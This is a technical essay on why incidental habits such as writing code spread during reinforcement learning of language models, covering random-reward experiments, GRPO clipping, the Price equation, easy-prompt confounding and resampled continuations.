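The cleanest test of averaging is to train a model on rewards that carry no information. If a coin toss decides whether each rollout scores 1 or 0, every habit is incidental, and averaging should leave each one where it started, apart from drift. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey the errors of the programs that score rollouts, and they put the point as a formula. Random errors scale the learning signal by

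J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻,

where ρ⁺ is the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts and ρ⁻ is the share of right answers that it rejects. A coin toss accepts half of the wrong answers and rejects half of the right ones, so J = 0.

### A large gain from coin tosses

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) ran this test on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. They trained it with GRPO for 300 steps, with 16 rollouts per prompt and no penalty for moving away from the starting model. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH. True rewards raised this by 29.1 percentage points, and random rewards raised it by 21.4.

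Shao and colleagues also rewarded each rollout with probability 0.7, 0.3 or 0.001 instead of 0.5, and accuracy eventually rose by 15 to 20 points each time. At 0.001, only about one group in 60 contains a rewarded rollout, and the other groups produce no update. With a probability of zero, nothing changed because every advantage was zero.

One habit grew along with accuracy. In 65% of its answers to MATH-500, the untrained model wrote Python code and predicted its output, although it could not run the code. After training on random rewards, this share reached 95.6%. The change explains most of the gain in accuracy. At step 150 of the random-reward run, the model solved 78 more problems than before training, and 64 of these came from the problems on which it had switched from prose to code. Shao and colleagues also raised the untrained model's accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4% by making it begin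 each answer with "Let's solve this using Python".

Random rewards rarely helped other models. Versions of Meta's Llama and of OLMo2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, mostly stayed the same or got worse. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved clearly with every kind of reward except the random one.

### The same habit under true rewards

Shao and colleagues also tracked code use during training on true rewards, and here it followed the association between code and success.

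| Model | Code use before training | Accuracy with code | Accuracy without code | Code use with true rewards | Code use with random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0% | 60.9% | 28.0% | Rose, then fell to 47% by step 150 | 82% at step 150, later up to 95.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2% | 39.9% | 61.5% | Fell | Did not fall |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98.0% | 21.0% | 40.0% | Fell | Did not fall |

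In Qwen2.5-7B, the general-purpose counterpart, using code made answers worse. The association between code and success was about −0.016, so the average update should discourage code, and code use did fall with true rewards. Random rewards carried no such signal, and code use persisted.

In Qwen2.5-Math-7B the association was about +0.075 before training, and code use rose sharply at first. Then the model got better at solving problems in prose. By step 150, it was right on 82% of the problems it answered without code and 74% of those it answered with code, so the association had changed sign, and code use fell. These accuracies come from different problems, and the model may have kept code for the harder ones, so they only approximate the comparison GRPO makes within a group. Still, when rewards are true, the direction of change in code use matches the sign of the association in both Qwen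 models. It is unclear why code use rose in Qwen2.5-Math-7B when rewards were random.

### Drift or bias

A habit can spread under random rewards by drift or through a bias in the algorithm. Under drift, runs that differ only in their random numbers should scatter about equally above and below the starting point, and averaging over more rollouts should reduce the scatter. A bias pushes in the same direction whatever the rewards are, so most runs should move the same way, and a larger batch should not prevent it.

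With random rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's code use rose from 65% to more than 90%. A rough calculation suggests that drift in a single habit would be too slow to explain this. Suppose that one parameter sets how often the model uses code. With true rewards, the average push on it is 0.075 per update. With random rewards, the average is zero and the standard deviation is about 0.021 for an update on 128 rollouts, the number that Shao and colleagues used. If these values stayed the same for 100 updates, true rewards would push the parameter by 7.5 in total, while random rewards would typically push it by about 0.2 in either direction. The calculation probably understates drift, because random pushes on thousands of other tokens in each rollout also change parameters that code use depends on. Nobody has measured how much this adds.

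### How clipping treats likely and unlikely tokens

Shao and colleagues attribute the rise to clipping, a safeguard that GRPO takes over from PPO. In their set-up the model answers 64 prompts 16 times each, and the 1,024 rollouts then supply eight updates of 128 rollouts. By the second update the model has already changed, and it is no longer quite the model that wrote the rollouts. The algorithm therefore computes a ratio for each token,

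ρ = π_new(token) / π_old(token),

where π_old is the policy that sampled the rollouts and π_new is the current one. The part of the objective that belongs to the token is

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) × A),

where A is the rollout's advantage and the clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2 with the nearer limit. Clipping then works as follows.

1. At the first update on a batch, ρ = 1 for every token, and clipping changes nothing.
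2. If A is positive, the update makes the token more likely until ρ passes 1.2. The objective then stops increasing, so this rollout no longer pushes the token up.
3. If A is negative, the update makes the token less likely until ρ falls below 0.8, and then this rollout no longer pushes it down.
4. With random rewards, a token is as likely to get a push up as an equal push down. Between the limits, the pushes cancel on average. Above 1.2 only the downward pushes remain, and below 0.8 only the upward ones.

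The upper and lower limits thus have opposite effects, and both return a token towards the probability it had when the model sampled the batch. This alone would hold habits in place, so another asymmetry has to explain why common ones grow. In an example from Shao and colleagues, a token with a probability of 0.85 would reach the upper limit at 1.02. A probability cannot exceed 1, so clipping never pushes that token down. A token with a probability of 0.02 reaches the upper limit at only 0.024.

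The example omits the token's competitors, which matter because probabilities sum to one. Suppose that the model chooses between a usual token at 85% and an alternative at 15%, and that the alternative's upper and lower limits are 18% and 12%. Both limits are equally far from 15% in probability, but random updates take roughly equal steps in log-odds, where the upper limit is 0.22 away and the lower limit is 0.26 away. The alternative therefore reaches the upper limit slightly more often, so clipping pushes it down slightly more often than up, and the usual token gains a little.

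To test the account, Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three ways. They deleted it from the program, took a single update on all 1,024 rollouts, or sampled only enough rollouts for one update. With clipping, the average probability of the sampled tokens rose during training, and so did code use. Without it, the probability stayed roughly constant, and code use did not show the same rise within 650 steps. Accuracy rose consistently across runs with different random seeds when clipping was used. When clipping was deleted, accuracy varied enormously between runs, and some reached high accuracy by chance.

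These results are consistent with a bias when clipping is used and drift when it is not. The runs with a single update per batch were steadier, but they are weaker evidence because they made one-eighth as many updates. Each update also averaged over 1,024 rollouts, eight times as many as in the other runs, which would reduce drift about eightfold even if clipping had no effect.

In the first version of *Spurious Rewards*, from June 2025, Shao and colleagues called the clipping account a conjecture and left the exact mechanism to later work. In the revised abstract of February 2026, they present the clipping account as the explanation. In a lay summary added to the conference version, they write that more code can raise benchmark scores without teaching the model new reasoning skills.

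### Clipping without a useful signal

Chen and colleagues trained the same model with the same group size, learning rate and clipping range, but got the opposite accuracy results. Accuracy could fall with clipping and often rose without it. They used a different training program and its default prompt. The prompt may matter, because Shao and colleagues found that the untrained model's accuracy on MATH-500 ranged from 49.4% to 68.8% depending only on the prompt. The highest score came from a prompt of meaningless Latin placeholder text.

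Chen and colleagues also found that clipping affected about 0.1% of tokens on average and never more than 0.2%. They then derived that, in these settings, the unclipped part of the objective is at least 17 times as large as the correction made by the upper limit. They conclude that clipping bias provides no meaningful learning signal.

The bound covers only the upper limit, and it compares typical sizes but not directions. With random rewards, the unclipped part averages to zero over rollouts. A steady push 17 times smaller than the noise in a single rollout would match the accumulated noise after about 300 rollouts (17 squared), and each batch in these experiments has 1,024. The clipping correction may not be steady, and the true ratio may be much larger than 17, so this doesn't establish the clipping account, but the fact that clipping is rare isn't enough to refute it.

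The two groups agree that the model becomes more certain with clipping. Chen and colleagues tracked entropy, which is high when a policy spreads its probability over many options and low when it concentrates on a few. With clipping, entropy fell throughout training on random rewards, but it rose without clipping. Shao and colleagues likewise found that token probabilities rose only with clipping. This agreement matters more for the spread of habits than the dispute about accuracy, because it suggests that clipped training strengthens what the model already prefers, whether or not that helps. But both measurements are averages over tokens, so neither shows that any particular common habit must grow.

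Random updates can also change entropy without clipping. For a choice between two options, Chen and colleagues calculate that such updates on average concentrate probability if the likelier option has less than 82.4%, and spread it out if it has more. A policy that already gives one option a very high probability at most tokens would then gain entropy, as happened in their unclipped runs.

Their own explanation for the gains in accuracy is that random rewards do less "damage" when the model is strong enough to get most rollouts in a group right. They define damage as the advantage that true rewards would have given the correct rollouts minus the advantage that random rewards give them. The expected damage is 4 when 8 of 16 rollouts are correct, and 1.75 when 14 are. This fits the finding that stronger models improved more steadily. A stronger Llama variant, which had learned by imitating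 a better reasoning model, gained with random rewards, while the weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not.

But the formula does not explain why accuracy should rise at all. The expected damage equals the advantage that true rewards would have given, so random rewards give the correct rollouts an expected total of zero, however many there are. The damage is smaller for a strong model, but so is the advantage it would have gained from true rewards.

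### Benchmarks that the model had already seen

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that Qwen2.5's pretraining data included the test problems. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and had it continue. It reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems correctly. For Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a set of problems released later, the Qwen model reproduced none of the endings word for word and answered 2% of the problems correctly.

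They then generated new arithmetic problems, which no model could have memorised, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them. The model improved steadily with true rewards, while random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain. They also note that the official chat template, a standard wrapping around the question, lowers the untrained model's score on MATH-500. Much of the apparent gain from training only restores the accuracy the model already had without the template.

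Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, looked for gains from random rewards on tasks that models were already good at but had not memorised. One was Operation, a logic puzzle task. Neither model tested could complete any of its truncated questions, which suggests that they had not memorised it. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on Operation from 27.2% to 53.6%, and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's from 60.4% to 69.2%. On unfamiliar tasks, random rewards did little or lowered accuracy, whereas true rewards still worked. Contamination may therefore account for part of the gain on MATH-500, but random rewards can help without it.

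Neither result explains why code use rose. If a model has memorised solutions that include code, writing more code may well bring more correct answers, but a random reward doesn't depend on whether an answer is correct. Contamination helps to explain only why the habit was useful in Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

By default, *Mirage or Method?* used DAPO, a variant of GRPO that raises the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.8. In the choice between two tokens above, the alternative would have to move 0.30 in log-odds to reach the upper limit but only 0.26 to reach the lower one. This reverses the asymmetry, so clipping should slightly favour the unlikely token. Random rewards nevertheless raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 from 40.8% to 57.5%, so the gain in accuracy probably doesn't depend on the asymmetry between the limits of 0.8 and 1.2. The paper does not report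 code use for these runs, so we can't conclude the same about the habit.

### Sixteen pairs of runs

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examines the role of the starting model. It proposes that random-reward training draws out dormant abilities, which are skills the model has acquired but seldom uses. The main experiment compared two checkpoints (saved copies) of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of pretraining and the other after training on a further five billion tokens of more carefully selected text. Both trained on the same stored rollouts with the same random rewards, so any difference in outcome had to come from the checkpoints. Each comparison used 16 paired runs of 500 updates, tested on newly generated arithmetic problems.

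| Checkpoint that wrote the rollouts | Checkpoint that trained on them | Accuracy before | Mean change (points) | Accuracy of the best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | +0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | +4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | +2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | +13.7 | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint gained more from either set of rollouts. The number of correct rollouts in a group, which is the explanation Chen and colleagues give, can't explain this difference because the same rollouts got rewards by luck in both cases. The clipping account could still fit it, since that account depends on what the model already prefers.

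The spread within each condition is more informative about drift. In the second row of the table, the best run gained 66.5 points. The mean over all 16 runs was 4.5, so the other 15 gained about 0.4 points on average. The best run was lucky, and the design may exaggerate such luck because the stored rollouts stay the same for all 500 updates. Chance pairings between a habit and a reward therefore do not disappear as they would with fresh sampling.

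A positive mean is also weak evidence of a bias when accuracy starts so low. A run that begins at 13.5% can lose at most 13.5 points but gain up to 86.5, so even a symmetrical random walk in the underlying habits could raise the average. In another experiment, Mao and colleagues trained eight copies of the later checkpoint with random rewards. The mean gain was 26.8 points, but four runs finished between 59.0% and 77.5%, and the other four together gained almost nothing. They repeated this at twelve checkpoints from the same stage of training. The mean change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points at only three checkpoints.

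The prompt's instruction also matters. Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, and the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction as well, no run ever exceeded 23%. They conclude that the prompt brings out useful behaviour, which some of the random updates then reinforce. This is compatible with drift, since the prompt determines which habits appear in the rollouts and the updates strengthen some of them by chance.

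### The runs that nobody has published

In Shao and colleagues' experiments, accuracy rose consistently across seeds in runs with clipping, as it did at each of four reward probabilities. If accuracy had been equally likely to rise or fall at each probability, it would have risen at all four one time in 16. In the unclipped runs and most of Mao and colleagues' runs, accuracy scattered as we would expect from drift. Chen and colleagues found that accuracy could fall with clipping, which we would not expect if clipping favoured a habit that always helped.

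Accuracy is a poor substitute for a habit's frequency, however, because it combines the effects of many habits, some helpful and some harmful. Shao and colleagues plot accuracy for each seed but show only one curve of code use per condition. Chen and colleagues report entropy, and Mao and colleagues report accuracy. None of them reports how often one named habit occurs before and after training in each of many runs, which would most directly distinguish drift from bias.

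Sixteen runs with clipping and sixteen without would do much to distinguish drift from a bias towards likely tokens. If drift were the only cause, a habit would rise in 13 or more of 16 runs only about 1% of the time. Recording several habits, including some that start well below 50%, would help further. A bias towards likely tokens should make code use rise from 65% and a rarer alternative shrink in most runs, whereas drift could move either one up or down. Repeating the runs with more rollouts per update, but the same number of updates and clipping range, would then show whether averaging makes the effect smaller.

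## What if the habit follows from the choice that earned the reward?

A fresh batch breaks up chance pairings between choices that the policy makes independently. But if a useful early choice usually leads the model to write something harmless later, the pairing comes from the policy itself. The next batch will contain it too, and a larger batch will only give a more precise estimate of it.

### A choice and its companion

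Suppose a model solving geometry problems decides early on whether to set up coordinates. It does so in half of its rollouts (choice C), and it succeeds in 80% of the rollouts with C and 20% of those without. Later it may number the steps of its solution, a habit H that has no effect on whether the answer is right. It does this in 90% of the rollouts with C and 10% of those without. These figures and everything derived from them below are hypothetical, not measured.

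| Kind of rollout | Share of all rollouts | Success rate | Successes, as a share of all rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| C and H | 45% | 80% | 36% |
| C without H | 5% | 80% | 4% |
| H without C | 5% | 20% | 1% |
| Neither | 45% | 20% | 9% |

Half of the rollouts contain H, half succeed, and 37% do both. For yes-or-no features, covariance is the same as the association defined earlier, so the covariance of H with reward is 0.37 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.12. The association between C and H is D = 0.45 − 0.25 = 0.20. The covariance of H with reward equals D times 0.6, the amount by which C raises the success rate.

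The covariance is 0.12 at any batch size. Using more rollouts only reduces the standard deviation of the estimate, from about 0.055 with 16 rollouts to about 0.002 with 10,000.

But the average direct push on H is zero. By the time the model chooses whether to use H, it has already chosen whether to use C. Rollouts with C succeed 80% of the time with or without H, so the choice of H matters no more than the choice between "So" and "Thus". H also makes no difference in rollouts without C. The parameter for C gets an average push of 0.15. Unlike the batch in which every success restated the problem, this one contains exceptions, such as successes with C but not H, so the update correctly gives H no credit.

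H spreads anyway, because C spreads and H follows C. If C appears in a share c of rollouts, H appears in 0.1 + 0.8c of them.

| Rollouts with C | Rollouts with H | Success rate | D | Covariance of H with reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 75% | 70% | 65% | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| 90% | 82% | 74% | 0.072 | 0.043 |
| 100% | 90% | 80% | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the association is gone only because every rollout now contains C, so H can no longer vary with it, and nothing has separated the two. H stays at 90% because, on average, training pushes it neither up nor down there, just as at 50%.

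### The covariance rule

The rise of H is an instance of a general rule. Let f(y) be 1 if rollout y contains some habit and 0 otherwise, and suppose that an update multiplies the probability of each rollout by a factor that grows with its reward:

π_new(y) = π(y) exp(ηR(y)) / Z.

Here η is the learning rate and Z is whatever number makes the new probabilities sum to one. When η is small, exp(ηR) is close to 1 + ηR and Z is close to 1 + ηR̄, where R̄ is the average reward. The new probability is then approximately π(y)[1 + η(R(y) − R̄)]. Multiplying by f(y) and summing over all rollouts gives the change in the habit's frequency:

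Δf̄ ≈ η Σ π(y) (R(y) − R̄) f(y) = η Cov(f, R).

With η = 0.1, the first update in the example raises C by 1.5 percentage points and H by 1.2. The rule holds only to first order, meaning for small changes. If H kept rising at its initial rate, it would reach 98% after 40 updates, but it would actually reach about 83% because the covariance shrinks as C becomes common.

The multiplying update is also a simplification. An ordinary gradient step on the log-odds of C would at first raise C and H a quarter as fast, though in the same proportion to each other. Optimisers that rescale each parameter's step differ even more from the multiplying update.

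Evolutionary biologists have used the same covariance since the 1960s. *The Price equation program* (2018) traces it to Alan Robertson, of the Hill–Robertson effect, and to George Price, who published it in a more general form in 1970. If w is an individual's fitness relative to the population average and z is the value of some trait, the Price equation is

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz).

The first term, selection, covers changes in how common different individuals are. The second, transmission, covers changes in the trait between parent and offspring. If offspring inherit the trait unchanged, only the first term, the covariance, remains. The hitchhiking formula for the plant with striped petals is a special case in which w depends on the salt-tolerance variant A and z indicates whether the plant has the stripe.

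*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) applies the equation to language models. Each rollout takes the place of an individual, and w is the rollout's probability after an update divided by its probability before. The transmission term is zero for any habit visible in the text, such as using a numbered list, because a given text has or lacks the habit whichever version of the model wrote it.

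### Why the covariance is positive when the push is zero

The covariance of 0.12 and the direct push of zero measure different things. The Price equation gives the total change in H, whatever produced it. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law*, calls the equation's forms "simply notational descriptions for change". Frank also shows how to divide the total among its sources by writing the selection term as a matrix of trait covariances multiplied by a list of regression coefficients, each of which measures how fitness varies with one trait when the others stay fixed.

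In the example, the coefficient is 0.6 for C and 0 for H. The variance of each is 0.25 and their covariance is 0.20, so the changes, apart from the factor η, are

- for C: 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.20 × 0 = 0.15
- for H: 0.20 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.12.

The term 0.25 × 0 is H's direct share, and 0.20 × 0.6 is what it owes to C.

This division depends on having C in the list. A regression of success on H alone gives H a coefficient of 0.48, because 74% of rollouts with H succeed and 26% of those without it do. *Causal attribution by the chain rule* (2026) reviews work that relates such coefficients to interventions, in which an experimenter sets one variable and observes the outcome. Forcing the model to number its steps, or forbidding it to, would leave its success rate at 50%, while forcing C would raise it to 80%.

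The order of the two decisions also matters. Suppose the model first decided whether to number its steps, and numbering then led it to set up coordinates 90% of the time. The frequencies in the first table and the covariance would be the same, but H would now raise the expected reward by making C more likely, so it would get a direct push. We therefore can't tell from a covariance of 0.12 whether the habit leads to the useful choice or only follows from it.

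### How recombination would treat H

Free recombination would halve D in every generation. Suppose that between updates we swapped the later parts of randomly paired rollouts, and the policy adopted the result. After one swap, H would follow C 70% of the time instead of 90%, and would appear without C 30% of the time instead of 10%. D would fall to 0.10 and the covariance with reward to 0.06. With η = 0.1, H would gain about 1.2 points at the first update, 0.6 at the second and 0.3 at the third. It would end near 52%, while C would still spread to every rollout.

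Reinforcement learning has no step that works like recombination. New rollouts break up chance pairings, but the habit H follows the choice C 90% of the time in every new batch, like neighbouring genes on a chromosome that never recombines.

### Evidence from training runs

In *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the covariance rule by fixing their predictions before training. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the reward comes from a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer. They retrained a reward model to value headers, list markers, closing summaries and lists of resources more or less than before, in eight combinations. They then continued training six copies of a 1.7-billion-parameter policy against each version for 200 steps.

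Their forecast was the covariance between each feature and the change in reward, computed from 16 responses to each of 200 prompts. In two of the eight combinations, responses grew so long that many hit the length limit, and a rule set in advance excluded those combinations from the main analysis. In the other six, the forecast got the direction right in all 20 cases where it had the same sign for every starting policy, and it explained 82% of the change in headers, list markers and length.

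Another forecast, based on how much the score fell when Wang and colleagues deleted a feature from a response, explained only 50%. Nearly all the difference between the two forecasts came from length, where this one explained 7% and the covariance explained 84%. Nobody had set out to reward length, but they suggest that longer responses, which tended to carry the favoured formatting, also scored higher under the new models. The covariance with the whole reward includes this effect, which a list of deliberately rewarded features would miss.

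The same experiment gives mixed direct evidence that one feature can carry another. Headers and list markers tend to occur together in answers to the same prompt. When the reward model rewarded headers more, list markers rose early in training by 0.27 standard deviations, as hitchhiking would predict. When it rewarded list markers more, headers fell by 0.12. Wang and colleagues attribute the fall to the reward model, which gave less reward for one feature when the other was already present. Both effects had faded by step 200. Association within the policy's responses is therefore not enough to predict whether a companion feature will rise or fall, since the reward may also depend on the combination.

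A covariance measured at the start also goes out of date. Wang and colleagues recomputed some of theirs at step 400, after changing the reward model to reward formatting less. In one condition the covariance had doubled, and in another, with a weaker penalty for moving away from the starting policy, it had changed sign. The change in the example is milder, with the covariance falling gradually from 0.12 to zero.

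Soubki and colleagues report three experiments that bear on H to different degrees. The cleanest is a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 ready-made answers to each. Every answer has a hidden quality, which sets its chance of reward, and a trait that the reward ignores. Over 2,000 GRPO updates, the trait rose when it was more common among good answers and fell when it was more common among bad ones. The result is hard to dispute, but the set-up guarantees much of it, because each answer is indivisible and the policy could never learn to produce an answer's quality without its trait.

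In the second experiment, a small Qwen model answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions whose prompts included a suggested answer. The reward depended only on correctness. Models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion in later tests, while those trained with suggestions that were right 10% or 25% of the time did not. Soubki and colleagues treat this as hitchhiking. But if a model would otherwise guess among four options, copying a suggestion that is right half the time increases its reward. The reward therefore reinforced copying directly, which makes copying closer to C than to H.

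The third experiment tracked 15 features of a model's internal activity during 20 updates on school mathematics problems. Features associated with correct answers before training generally became stronger, and those associated with wrong answers generally became weaker. Most of this change happened in the first five updates, although accuracy kept improving afterward. This looks more like H, but nobody knows whether the features helped produce the correct answers.

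In the two experiments on language models, the Price equation also reproduced the measured changes closely, with a correlation of 0.98 for the internal features. We learn little about hitchhiking from this agreement, because the equation is true by definition and the calculation uses the updated model's probabilities. A good match mainly confirms that the samples were large enough. Soubki and colleagues describe the method as accounting, not as a forecast.

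Studies of entropy show how much the rule's accuracy depends on training conditions. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) used a covariance approximation to estimate the change in entropy across each of 44 pairs of successive checkpoints. It got the sign right for 42 pairs, with an R² of 0.937. An earlier paper, *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025), found only weak correlations. It suggests that the optimiser may be the cause, since the theory assumes plain gradient steps and practical training does not use them.

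### Habits that go with easy prompts

A habit can also correlate with success because it is more common on easier prompts. Suppose half the prompts are easy, with a 90% success rate, and half are hard, with a 10% success rate. The model ends its answer with a one-line summary, habit G, on 80% of the easy prompts and 20% of the hard ones. For any given prompt, the summary is independent of whether the answer is right.

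Half of all rollouts contain G, half succeed, and 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 37% do both. The covariance between G and success is 0.12, the same as for H, but it is zero within each prompt.

The policy gradient depends only on the covariance within prompts. An update can change how the model answers a prompt but not which prompts the developers supply, so it cannot shift probability from hard prompts to easy ones. Each rollout pushes G by its advantage times (g − p), where g is 1 if the rollout has a summary and p is the probability of a summary for that prompt. On easy prompts p is 0.8 and on hard ones 0.2, and in both cases (g − p) averages to zero regardless of the reward. Wang and colleagues therefore compute the covariance within each prompt and then average over prompts.

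Only noise remains, and comparing rollouts within a group reduces it. With a single baseline of 0.5 for the whole batch, each rollout's contribution to the push on G has a standard deviation of 0.2. Using each prompt's true success rate as the baseline lowers this to 0.12, which reduces the noise as much as using 2.8 times as many rollouts would.

This distinction affects how to interpret the internal features that Soubki and colleagues tracked. They chose the features by correlating each one with correctness across pooled answers to 150 questions. Some features may therefore have resembled G, and an association with easy questions would have given training no reason to strengthen them. That might explain part of the early plateau, but the paper doesn't separate the two kinds of correlation.

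### Imitating the successes

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning samples many rollouts, uses the same checker to keep the correct ones, and trains the model to imitate them. In the example with easy and hard prompts, nine of every ten kept rollouts would come from easy prompts, and 74% of the kept rollouts would contain the summary, compared with 50% of all sampled rollouts.

Whether this spreads G depends on how the kept set is used in training. On average, a small first imitation step on fresh rollouts doesn't push G up or down, for the same reason a policy gradient step doesn't. A model that had learned to tell easy prompts from hard ones would keep using summaries on 80% of the easy prompts and 20% of the hard ones. G is more likely to spread when a different model learns from the kept set, or when training goes over the set many times. A model that learned a single frequency for all prompts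 would write summaries 74% of the time. Real models presumably fall between these two cases.

The tilt towards easy prompts is well documented. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on a counting task with 100 prompts, 34 of them hard for the model. Sampling 192 times per prompt gave 7,961 correct samples, of which only 595 (7%) came from the hard prompts. Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Better, Faster*, sampled ten solutions to each of about 8,300 medical questions. Even their largest model, with 7 billion parameters, failed all ten attempts on more than 500 of them. *DART-Math* (2024) reports that problems from the hardest level of the MATH training set lost 51.1% of their share in a widely used set of synthetic solutions. According to *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling* (2024), the imbalance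 grows when a model repeatedly trains on its own solutions, until solutions to difficult problems almost disappear.

Zhong and colleagues also restart from the original model in each round and train it on the newly kept solutions. Habits from easy prompts seem most likely to spread in this setup, because the model being trained isn't the one that wrote the rollouts.

GRPO weights prompts differently, because the expected size of its comparison between successes and failures depends on p(1 − p), where p is now the success rate for the prompt. This is 0.09 for both the easy and the hard prompts in the example, and zero for prompts that the model always or never solves. Chaudhry found that GRPO beat imitation by 8 to 11 percentage points on test problems, and that most of its gain over the untrained model came from hard problems.

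Chaudhry's other results count against attributing this to the weighting of prompts. Restricting imitation to the 73 prompts on which the untrained model sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed lowered the score by 2.7 points compared with using all 100. Drawing new samples from the improving model in three rounds recovered about 30% of the gap. These studies establish that imitation overweights easy prompts, but none of them tracked an incidental habit, so they don't establish how far a habit like G spreads as a result.

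### What siblings can and cannot show

Geneticists have long known the problem of G as population stratification. Suppose that a variant with no effect on height is common in a region where people happen to eat better. Across the whole country, carriers of the variant will be taller on average. One remedy is to compare siblings, because they share their ancestry and much of their upbringing, and each receives one of a parent's two copies at random. If siblings with the variant are no taller on average than siblings without it, the national association came from the region.

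The rollouts in a GRPO group are like siblings because they all answer the same prompt, and G loses its association with success within the group just as the variant loses its association with height within a family. But family studies have a weakness that also applies to GRPO. Children inherit long unbroken segments of chromosome, so if a variant that doesn't affect height lies beside one that does, the taller sibling will usually have both, and comparing siblings can't show which is responsible. To separate them, geneticists need descendants in whom a crossover fell between the two variants.

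In the geometry example, rollouts in a group differ in C, and H varies with C. Comparing rollouts to the same prompt therefore removes the problem with G but not the one with H.

### Cutting a rollout and writing a new ending

The closest equivalent to a crossover in reinforcement learning is to cut a rollout partway, keep the beginning, and have the model generate new endings. Since the endings share the same beginning, differences between their outcomes must come from what follows the cut.

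Qian, Mosallanezhad and colleagues (2026), in *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation*, applied this to two 30-billion-parameter reasoning models, one from Nvidia's Nemotron family and one from the Qwen family. They were concerned about reasoning that doesn't support the final answer. They kept the first 90% of the reasoning in correct rollouts and had the model write the endings again. For short correct rollouts on hard mathematics problems, only 74% of the new endings were correct on average, so the original successes had involved a good deal of luck. A substantial share of failed rollouts turned out to have been on the right track.

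Their training method works as follows.

1. For each of 128 prompts, the model samples 16 rollouts.
2. The algorithm cuts each rollout at 90% of its reasoning, and the model writes eight continuations from that point.
3. The average reward of the continuations replaces the rollout's own reward, and GRPO computes advantages from these averages.
4. If a rollout ended in a wrong answer but now has a positive advantage, one of its correct continuations takes its place in the batch.

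The continuations roughly double the computation used for sampling. Qian and colleagues compared the method with ordinary GRPO and with GRPO using 128 rollouts per prompt, which takes eight times as much computation per step. The scores below are their results averaged over three years of the AIME mathematics contest or over two versions of a coding benchmark.

| Model and task | GRPO, 16 rollouts per prompt | GRPO, 128 rollouts per prompt | 16 rollouts, 8 continuations each |
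|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron, mathematics | 90.8% | 90.6% | 93.8% |
| Qwen, mathematics | 90.3% | 88.3% | 91.4% |
| Nemotron, coding | 71.7% | 70.7% | 72.7% |
| Qwen, coding | 72.6% | 73.2% | 74.5% |

Resampling came first in all four settings, while the larger groups beat ordinary GRPO in only one. On the 2026 contest, the Nemotron model reached 95.4% with resampling, against 91.5% with ordinary GRPO. Qian and colleagues picked each run's best checkpoint using the same tests, which inflates the margins a little, and a year's contest has only 30 problems. Still, eight times as much averaging barely helped here, while resampling a new ending from a shared beginning helped somewhat. An update on 2,048 rollouts may already average well enough.

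The position of the cut matters. Keeping half or three quarters of the reasoning worked nearly as well as keeping 90%. Keeping a quarter or less made the model worse than before training. Keeping 99% gave 90.6% on the 2026 contest, because by that point the text often already includes the answer. Two continuations per rollout gave most of the benefit, with 94.6%.

In the geometry example, if the cut falls before C, the model chooses again in every continuation, so the expected score is 0.5 whether or not the original rollout set up coordinates. Training then reinforces neither C nor H, which fits the poor results of early cuts. If the cut falls after C, the expected score is 0.8 with C and 0.2 without it. Averaging eight continuations reduces the standard deviation of that score from 0.4 to about 0.14, so the credit assigned to C is much less noisy.

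H's covariance with the new score is still 0.12, whether the cut falls before or after the model numbers its steps. With resampling, a rollout's score depends little, if at all, on its own last tenth, so a lucky final guess no longer earns reward for everything before it. But the policy itself links C and H. Every continuation that starts after C is generated with C in its context, so the model still numbers its steps nine times in ten.

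Cutting the reasoning into smaller segments would not change this. VinePPO, an earlier method that Qian and colleagues consider too computationally demanding for long reasoning, samples continuations at every reasoning step. In the example, the expected reward would rise from 0.5 to 0.8 when the model sets up coordinates, then stay at 0.8 when it numbers its steps. H would hardly drift, but it would still rise to 90% along with C.

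The replacement step in the double-rollout method puts a kind of recombinant into the batch, with a beginning from one sample and an ending from another. But in a real crossover, the second part of the chromosome comes from a different parent, which may never have carried the useful variant. The equivalent would be to join the opening of a rollout with C to the ending of a rollout without it, and the resulting text would often make no sense.

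## What if the habit and the skill use the same parameters?

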